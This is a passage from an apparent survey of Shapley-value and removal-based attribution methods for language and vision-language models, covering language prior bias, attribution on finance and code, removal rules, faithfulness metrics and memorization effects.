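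This result is easier to obtain on this benchmark because the text-only answer is usually wrong, so a model that moves away from it is usually right. On two sets of ordinary images, where common sense is more often right, the AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 0.631 and 0.640. The shares also add up to a total that depends on the distance between the full answer and the text-only answer, which takes only two runs of the model to measure. A comparison with this simpler distance would show how much LPB adds.

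The images were also very small, at most 160 pixels on the longer side for most of the models, so some errors may have come from details that the model couldn't see. The paper notes that a high LPB is appropriate when a question can be answered from the text. It also warns against comparing average scores across models, because the divergences have different scales, but it still takes the lower averages of the larger Qwen3-VL models as a sign that size reduces the bias.

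### Using the bias score to improve models

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* next adds LPB to the training loss. To save computation, this version has two players, the whole question and the whole image, and needs four runs per example. Eight models were each trained twice on 6,000 yes-or-no questions about ordinary images, once with the LPB term and once without. With the term, accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP was 4.5 percentage points higher on average, over three random seeds. Seven models improved, by up to 7.9 points, and one lost 0.4. Training without the term raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over the original models.

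The gain is more convincing because the training and test questions came from different datasets. But the LPB term pushes a model away from its text-only answer, and doing so raises its score on VLind-Bench-LP. A harder test would check whether the model also stays accurate on ordinary images, where the text-only answer is often right.

The score can also guide a search for better prompts. GPT-5.4 mini proposed short instructions to place before each question that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered wrongly, and the search kept the instruction with the lowest LPB for each question. GPT-5.4 mini saw earlier instructions and their scores, but not the image, the question or the correct answer. The search corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers (30.2%), compared with 1.9% for a fixed neutral instruction.

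These percentages probably exaggerate the benefit. The questions had only two possible answers and the model had got all of them wrong, so any change of answer counted as a correction. The search could try up to 38 instructions per question, while the comparison used one. To show a net benefit, the search would also have to leave most of the already correct answers unchanged.

### Financial text and code

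In finance, the payoff is sometimes a probability and sometimes a number that the model generates. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) first studied FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial text as positive, neutral or negative. Their payoff was the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", and they replaced absent phrases with neutral ones. For a statement that a company had reported strong earnings for the quarter, "strong" received 0.95 of a total rise of 0.98, and "earnings" received 0.05. When they changed "strong" to "stable", "stable" received 0.57 and "earnings" rose to 0.34. Unlike "strong", "stable" evidently needs "earnings" to sound positive.

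They also used the scores to diagnose an error. BART, another language model, sorted company descriptions into sectors. It gave a hedge fund that trades with AI a 0.64 probability of being a technology company and a 0.14 probability of being in finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" accounted for 0.50 of the technology probability. "Quantitative investment management" added only 0.11 to the finance probability, so the model seems to have responded weakly to financial terms. Both experiments concern probabilities of labels, which needn't depend on the same words as a next-token prediction.

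A larger experiment asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risks described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. The players were the headings of the risk section, the baseline was an empty text, and Chen and Guo averaged the results of 30 runs. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022 received a score of 10.0:

| Heading | Average share |
|---|---|
| Credit risks | 4.04 |
| Market and liquidity risks | 2.75 |
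| Operational risks | 1.02 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory risks | 1.01 |
| Strategic, reputational and other risks | 0.96 |
| General risk factors | 0.22 |

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and Chen and Guo conclude that the scores captured the factors behind its failure. However, rising interest rates and a rush of withdrawals were central to the collapse, and the heading that covers them came second. Wells Fargo, which did not collapse, also scored 10.0. GPT-5.2 may also have known about the collapse, since it came out much later. The shares show which headings influenced its rating, but they are poor evidence that the model could have foreseen the failure.

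For code, *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses larger players that match how programmers think about a request. In a prompt for a function that deals with vowels, for example, the task description, the rule about capital letters and the definition of a vowel are separate players. The paper's method, FeatureSHAP, removes different combinations of these players and measures how similar the new output is to the original. It works for both generated code and code summaries.

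FeatureSHAP gave scores close to zero to irrelevant material that was inserted as a test and left the model's output unchanged. These scores were lower than those from random attribution or from a language model asked to rate the parts. The test somewhat favours low scores, because material that leaves the output unchanged has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Its Shapley value could still have been larger if the material had affected the output when other parts were missing.

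Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 professionals, who found the explanations meaningful and said the explanations made them more confident in judging the model's output. Greater confidence is useful only if the explanations are correct, which the survey could not establish. As with TokenSHAP, the payoff does not reflect changes in probability that leave the output the same.

### When the payoff is task success

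The contrast with conditional probabilities is greatest when the payoff is a test score. In *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), the players are five parts of an AI agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks and calculated exact Shapley values.

| Part | HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
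|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Reflection | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | 0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning made the agent worse on average in both tests. Over ten repetitions on HotpotQA, the agent with tools alone scored 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the agent with all five parts. The penalty shrank in a larger Llama model and almost disappeared in Claude Haiku 4.5, so it may not apply to the strongest current models. Liu's scores measure what helps the agent succeed, but an instruction could greatly change the agent's token probabilities without affecting success, or in ways that help on some questions and hurt on others.

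*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2026) also measures task performance, using prompts that teach a task through examples. It divides the prompt's tokens into content words, common function words and template tokens that mark the format, then blocks the test question's attention to each group. Blocking the template and function words harmed performance more than blocking the content words. This result resembles Mohammadi's for answer instructions and the high scores that Shilpika and colleagues found for words such as "Question", although it does not come from a Shapley calculation.

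### Which findings would survive another removal rule?

Mohammadi tested whether the low attribute share for Qwen 3.8 27B on the flight questions depends on replacing absent words with underscores. The median share was 19.1% with underscores. It stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when the absent words were deleted or replaced with random tokens, and when the payoff was a probability or log-probability. The low share therefore doesn't depend on the underscore, but deletion and random tokens also produce broken prompts, so fluent replacements could still produce a different share.

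The choice of players mattered much more. The median rose to 40.8% when each price or time formed one player with the words around it, and to 64.7% when all the words other than the four values formed a single player. Whether the products get a minority of the credit therefore depends on how the words are grouped into players. The game with edits is safer because it compares complete questions and needs no stand-in for a missing word, but its results depend on which edits the researcher includes. The GPT-2 gender experiment also needed no stand-ins, since it compared ordinary sentences about men and women.

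In the earlier comparison of six removal rules, the choice of rule hardly changed how answers ranked by language prior bias, but it did change the average scores. The table gives these averages separately for Qwen3-VL-4B's right and wrong answers.

| What replaces absent image regions | LPB, right answers | LPB, wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (attention blocked) | −0.411 | 0.181 | 0.592 |
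| Padding token | −0.467 | 0.034 | 0.501 |
| Average image values | −0.662 | −0.154 | 0.508 |
| Black image | −0.651 | −0.148 | 0.503 |
| Grey image | −0.516 | −0.030 | 0.486 |
| Blurred image | −0.422 | 0.138 | 0.560 |

Wrong answers have a higher LPB than correct ones under all six rules, so that finding looks robust. The sign of the score doesn't look robust, because the average for wrong answers is positive under three rules and negative under the other three. A score above zero therefore doesn't prove that a model followed its text-only answer.

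Oh and Schuler's finding about repetition would probably weaken under a rule that averages over plausible replacements, because such a rule gives little credit to repeated names. The effect of collocations should weaken less when the rest of the text doesn't reveal the first word. For example, "medical" would keep much of its credit for "hospital" if "military" would have fit the sentence just as well.

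The result for template tokens may be the most sensitive to how words are removed. Blocking only the test question's attention to the content words still lets them affect it indirectly, through the template tokens that follow them. Deleting the content words from the whole prompt would also remove this indirect effect, and might make them look far more important.

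## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

Suppose a program reports that "France" accounts for 0.41 of a rise in the probability of "Paris". This estimate may differ from the exact Shapley value because the program sampled too few coalitions. Even if the estimate is accurate, the game may describe the model badly, for example because the model behaves oddly on broken text. And if the game is sound too, the number may still not help anyone predict or correct what the model does.

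The Shapley axioms apply only to the step from the game to the scores, where they determine the exact value an estimate should match. They take the table of payoffs as given, so they can't show that the table describes the model. They also don't cover how a reader interprets the scores.

Estimation error is the easiest problem to detect. One can repeat the sampling and compare the results or, if the prompt is short, compute exact values by running the model on every coalition. But even exact values can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant feature gets zero.

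### A causal argument about absent words

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain how such a result can coexist with the null-player axiom. Their example is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. In the data, both inputs are always 0 or always 1, with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the attributions must sum to 1/2. If the values of absent inputs are drawn conditional on the present ones, each input gets 1/4, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. If they are drawn independently of the present ones, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0.

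The null-player axiom holds in both cases, but it applies to the game, not to $f$. The second player changes the payoff in the game with fitting replacements. Likewise, "Seine" received credit in the earlier on-manifold example, although the model ignored it.

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the second calculation measures what the inputs do. They treat the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output and ask what would happen if someone set some of them by hand. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks such an intervention,

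$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

Here $Y$ is the output, $X_S$ are the inputs we set, and $X_{\bar S}$ are the others, which keep their usual joint distribution. Any causal relations between features in the outside world don't matter here, because we can feed the algorithm any combination of inputs.

This argument applies well to prompts, since a user can change "France" and leave "Seine" alone. It establishes what an off-manifold payoff measures, but it doesn't make the model's behaviour on the resulting, often strange text any more informative.

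Changing one feature in the real world may change others, so *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains a feature's total effect and splits it into a direct part and an indirect part. The indirect part matters little within a fixed prompt but more in a long completion, where a prompt word can affect "Curie" by first making the model write "Marie".

### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both kinds of payoff have serious faults. Off-manifold payoffs depend on how a model behaves on inputs that did not appear in its training data. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on ordinary data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

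On-manifold payoffs avoid those inputs, but the shares then depend on which redundant features count as players. Suppose a model gives an answer only if the prompt contains both "capital" and "France", and "French" appears in exactly the same texts as "France". With "capital" and "France" as the only players, each gets 1/2. Adding "French" as a player gives "capital" 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, even if the model ignores "French". Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree if only one includes a stand-in for a protected feature. As a remedy, Frye and colleagues had earlier proposed counting only orders in which causes join before their effects. The shares then depend on causal knowledge that an analyst may lack.

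Kumar and colleagues also criticise linearity, which they call additivity, because the sum of two games often has no useful meaning. Without linearity, however, a rule could satisfy the other axioms while giving an equal share to every feature that has some effect. Their objection is weaker for language models, where linearity is useful for combining alternative answers and successive tokens. Franceschi and colleagues accept the criticism for payoffs that are random tokens and use their rule for mixtures instead.

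Even with linearity, the shares can be uninformative when inputs interact. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that both average zero, removing either one brings the expected output to zero. Inputs of 10 and 0.1 therefore each get 0.5 of the output of 1. The equal split correctly reflects that the output needs both inputs but shows nothing else about them, which is a reason to report large interactions alongside the shares.

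Another objection is that splitting the credit doesn't match what people want from an explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they prefer necessary causes. Kumar and colleagues, who make this objection, borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow long at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. The temperature is the better explanation, because neither mutation is necessary on its own. However, for a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, so it does rank the necessary cause first.

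Shapley values explain the gap between the output and a baseline, but the baseline may not correspond to any situation the user had in mind. With prompts, the analyst can choose a sensible alternative prompt as the baseline and a contrast between two tokens as the payoff. Franceschi and colleagues use their transition probabilities to provide contrasts.

Finally, a positive share doesn't show which way to change an input. Kumar and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so the single input gets a share of 2. But 2 is the function's maximum, so raising or lowering $x$ would reduce the output. A user of a language model who wants to know the effect of an edit can make the edit and run the model.

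### Is there a theory for open-ended text?

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) write in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* that they know of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for language models, especially for open-ended generation. They regard the existing methods as adaptations from tasks with fixed inputs and outputs, such as prediction from tabular data.

Shapley's uniqueness theorem holds for a language model, as it does for any table of payoffs. But there is no theory of which payoff and removal rule would capture a word's importance to a free-form answer. The probability of a fixed answer, the similarity of two texts and the success of a task all define valid games, and the axioms give no reason to choose one over another.

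Rauba and colleagues propose a method without coalitions. They replace each token with close substitutes, sample many answers to the original and altered prompts, and compare the two sets of answers by the similarity of their embeddings. A statistical test then checks whether the difference exceeds the ordinary variation between answers. This avoids badly broken text, but it measures how much the answers change when a word is replaced by a similar one, and that change can be small even if the answer depends on the word. For example, replacing "physician" with "doctor" may change nothing even if the profession is crucial.

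The results from Rauba and colleagues also show how hard it is to validate attributions without a known right answer. The rank correlations between seven models' token scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. They read this variation as evidence that the method detects real differences between models. But noise would also produce low correlations, and in their medical example none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect.

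Chen and Guo defend Shapley values for text with new axioms drawn from financial knowledge. They study the baseline version, in which a fixed neutral phrase replaces each absent one. One axiom concerns words that always push the output in the same direction. Let $\bar x_i$ be the actual phrase, $x'_i$ its neutral replacement and $z$ any choice of the other phrases. If

$$f(\bar x_i, z) \ge f(x'_i, z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

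then the score of $\bar x_i$ must not be negative. They prove that baseline Shapley values satisfy this. Their broader argument is that a method which behaves properly when we know what to expect deserves more trust when we don't.

The proof is sound, but the property is easy to satisfy. Under the condition, every marginal contribution of the phrase is zero or positive, so any average of them is too. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value therefore also satisfy the property, as long as they use the same replacements. The condition rarely holds in full. For example, "strong" makes a report of earnings sound better, but it could make a report of headwinds sound worse. Chen and Guo's results concern functions with a numerical output, such as a sentiment score, so they don't solve the problem Rauba and colleagues found of choosing a payoff for open-ended text.

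### Testing scores by removing words

Most evaluations test whether removing the words with high scores changes the output. The two standard measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which researchers usually credit to *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define both as an average over successive removals. In the notation of games, let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-scoring players and $B_k$ the $k$ lowest-scoring ones. Then

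$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k)\bigr], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus B_k)\bigr].$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing its top-ranked words quickly lowers the output probability, and low sufficiency, meaning that keeping only those words largely preserves it.

A deletion curve plots the output against the proportion of the prompt removed, starting with the highest scores. The area under it is roughly

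$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} v(N \setminus T_k) = v(N) - \text{Comp},$$

so a lower area is better. Walker and Ewetz used such curves to test CAGE, with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the removed sentences.

In the invented "Paris" game, the ranking of the words by Shapley value depends on whether the payoff is the probability or the log-probability. Both sets of values are exact. The table shows how each ranking performs when tested on the probability of "Paris".

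| Payoff behind the ranking | Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "France", "capital", "Seine" | 0.837 | 0.683 |
| Log-probability | "France", "Seine", "capital" | 0.860 | 0.783 |

The log-probability ranking has the best comprehensiveness of any order, even though the test uses probabilities. Once "France" is gone, "capital" adds only 0.02 to the probability, so removing "Seine" next lowers it more. The probability ranking has the best possible sufficiency, because "France" and "capital" together preserve most of the probability. Neither result shows that one set of scores is more correct than the other.

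These measures also use only the order of the scores. A method that gave "France" 0.9 and "capital" 0.001 would do exactly as well as one that gave them 0.41 and 0.30, as long as both ranked "Seine" last.

### Comparing models with a normalised score

Edin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness depends heavily on the model, even when the attributions are perfect. They use two linear models, each with four inputs equal to 1, so each input's true contribution is its coefficient.

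| Coefficients | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The second model scores better on both measures only because it depends mainly on one input. Interactions between inputs also affect the scores. If either of two inputs is enough for a model, removing only one doesn't change its output, which limits how high its comprehensiveness can be.

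To correct for this, they find the highest and lowest averages that any order of removal could produce for the given model and text. If $A$ is the average for the order under test,

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}.$$

The probability ranking in the "Paris" game has a normalised comprehensiveness of (0.837 − 0.683)/(0.860 − 0.683), or about 0.87. Finding the exact limits requires comparing $n!$ orders, although these involve only $2^n$ different altered texts. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates.

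Edin and colleagues tested twelve classifiers on reviews, news and pairs of sentences. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and quite poor for the second. Normalising often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a single model. On the AG-News dataset, for example, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 across models but 0.90 across methods. The team found eleven published studies that had compared models by the raw score.

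Tests that remove words at random have a different problem with scale. In one such test, each token's score is its probability of removal. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the test then removes twice as much text for a method with an average score of 0.6 as for one with an average of 0.3. Removing more text will probably change the output more, even if the method's scores are no better. They raise every score to a power $\alpha$ chosen to give all the methods the same average. With $\alpha = 1/2$, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 become 0.5 and 0.9. After this correction, no method dominated the sufficiency test on Llama and Mistral models.

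### Why a removal test favours methods like itself

Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods, gives the formula

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input and $\phi$ is the list of scores. The first term is the change that the scores predict, and the second is the actual change. If $I$ removes a random set of words $R$, this becomes

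$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R} \phi_i - \bigl(v(N) - v(N \setminus R)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The scores with the lowest infidelity are a least-squares fit to whichever changes the tester chose, so the choice of changes largely decides the winner. In the "Paris" game, one can remove either one word or two, with every set of that size equally likely:

| Words removed in the test | Infidelity of leave-one-out | Infidelity of Shapley values |
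|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.086 |
| Two | 0.127 | 0.082 |

Leave-one-out is perfect in the first row because the test repeats the leave-one-out calculation. If the test instead draws $R$ according to the Shapley kernel and considers only scores that satisfy efficiency, it measures the same error that KernelSHAP minimises, so the Shapley values must rank first.

Edin and colleagues note a related criticism, that removal tests can themselves be viewed as attribution methods, so a good result may show only that two methods are similar. They also give a case where no scores can match the effect of every removal. If a model outputs 1 when at least one of two inputs is present, removing only one changes nothing, so each score should be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores should add up to 1.

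A second kind of circularity arises when a test removes words in the same way as the attribution. In Mohammadi's flight question, a lone "B." among underscores made the answer "B" much more likely. A test that also filled the gaps with underscores would confirm the high score of "B.", even if part of that score came from the underscores, while a test with fluent replacements might not. Agreement between an attribution and a test is therefore stronger evidence when they remove words in different ways.

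*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four methods on three language models and found signs of this circularity. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random removals, came first in all nine main comparisons on a measure of how well scores predict the effects of removing different sets. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, came first in six of nine comparisons on how far the answer's log-probability fell after the top-scoring passage was removed. ContextCite came first in the other three, all on Llama 3 8B, so similarity to the test helps a method but doesn't guarantee that it will come first.

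### When the model already knows the answer

Removal tests assume that a model needs its input to produce the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on models' explanations of themselves, warns that a language model may instead answer from what it learned in training. Removing a relevant passage then changes little.

Suppose a passage names Marie Curie as the discoverer of radium. A model might give her name a probability of 0.98 with the passage and 0.95 without it, so the passage's log-probability score is ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.03. A passage that names the designer of an imaginary engine might raise the probability of the right name from 0.0001 to 0.98, for a score of 9.2. Both passages state the answer equally clearly. The low score correctly shows that the first passage hardly changed the output, but it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant or fails to support the answer.

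Information the model memorized in training contributes to the baseline, $v(\emptyset)$, which Shapley values don't divide among the passages. Reporting the baseline alongside the scores therefore helps readers interpret low scores. If the answer is already likely without any context, memorization is a plausible reason for low scores, though the wording of the question could also have made the answer predictable. If the answer is unlikely without context, a passage with a low score may be irrelevant or may repeat what another passage provides.

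Trinh and colleagues studied this by controlling what the models had learned. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM, which searches long contexts using scores similar to leave-one-out. They used Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, each in a base version and a version they fine-tuned on cybersecurity texts.

Trinh and colleagues' dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from a collection left out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o selected the passages for relevance and smoothed them into one document. For each method, the researchers then compared the ranking of the passages for the base model with the ranking for the fine-tuned one. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and puts half of its weight on the top passage.

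| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so several of these results are barely better than chance. Scores from the three methods that use the answer's log-probability also fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores, which come from comparing embeddings, changed only slightly.

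Trinh and colleagues treat low agreement as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should count whether or not the model has learned its content. That is reasonable if the goal is to find supporting evidence. If the goal is to identify what changes the output, a passage should score lower once fine-tuning has made it unnecessary. Repeating the comparison after fine-tuning on unrelated text would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the new knowledge and how much from unstable rankings.

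They also tested whether each method's scores could be used to label a passage as "in the weights" or "only in the context", using rules they added for this purpose. The questions were ones that the fine-tuned model could answer without context but the base model could not. The best accuracy was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. The reference labels are based only on which collection a passage came from, so some may be wrong. The model may have failed to learn something from the fine-tuning texts, or may have known something in the other passages from its original training. Even so, accuracy this close to chance gives no reason to use the scores to separate memory from context.

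A further measurement on the base models used accuracy instead of probabilities. With Qwen3 32B, TracLLM's top three passages alone gave the same gain in accuracy as the full context. Removing those three eliminated only 44% of that gain. The remaining passages evidently contained much of the same information, so a passage can be enough for a correct answer without being necessary.

### Tests with a known answer

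The strongest tests use cases where the experimenter knows what the output depends on. Examples include Edin and colleagues' linear models and Frye and colleagues' artificial outliers. With a language model, one can put a made-up fact, such as a random code, in the prompt and ask for it. The model can't have memorized the code, so changing it in the prompt should change the answer. Xiao and colleagues do this with lists of random keys and values.

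Such tests catch serious failures but are easy to pass. When one clue determines the answer, leave-one-out and Shapley values may both rank it first. That doesn't show that a method can divide credit correctly between "capital" and "France", where the right division depends on a convention. A harder test would plant two clues that work only together, or two copies of the same clue, and compare the scores with the exact values for that known game.

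An experimenter who plants irrelevant text, as in the test of TokenSHAP, has to check that the text doesn't change the output before counting a high score for it as an error.

### Do attributions help people?

Agreement with human judgement is a poor test of whether a score describes the model, because the model may have reached its answer in a different way than a person would. *ERASER* includes passages that people marked as supporting an answer, which can be used to measure how convincing an explanation is. Kumar and colleagues describe a case from a corporate data-science team in which managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions.

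A better test is whether people can predict the model's output more accurately with the scores than without them. Yin and Neubig's study ran this test on next-token predictions and found a small improvement, but it used gradient and erasure scores, so it doesn't show how much Shapley values would help.

Kumar and colleagues review studies of other models, with discouraging results. One found that many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP library but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another, by Weerts and colleagues, found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In a third, people predicted the output of a simple, transparent model better than that of a complex one, but transparency made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes. Edin and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect explanations persuaded physicians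 to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Predicting a model and catching its errors are thus separate abilities. One could test attributions of next-token probabilities directly by showing people a prompt, with or without scores, and asking how a particular edit would change the model's answer. Running the model on the edited prompt gives the correct response. Some edits would need to change redundant words or words that matter only together, because a single score per word is most likely to mislead in those cases.
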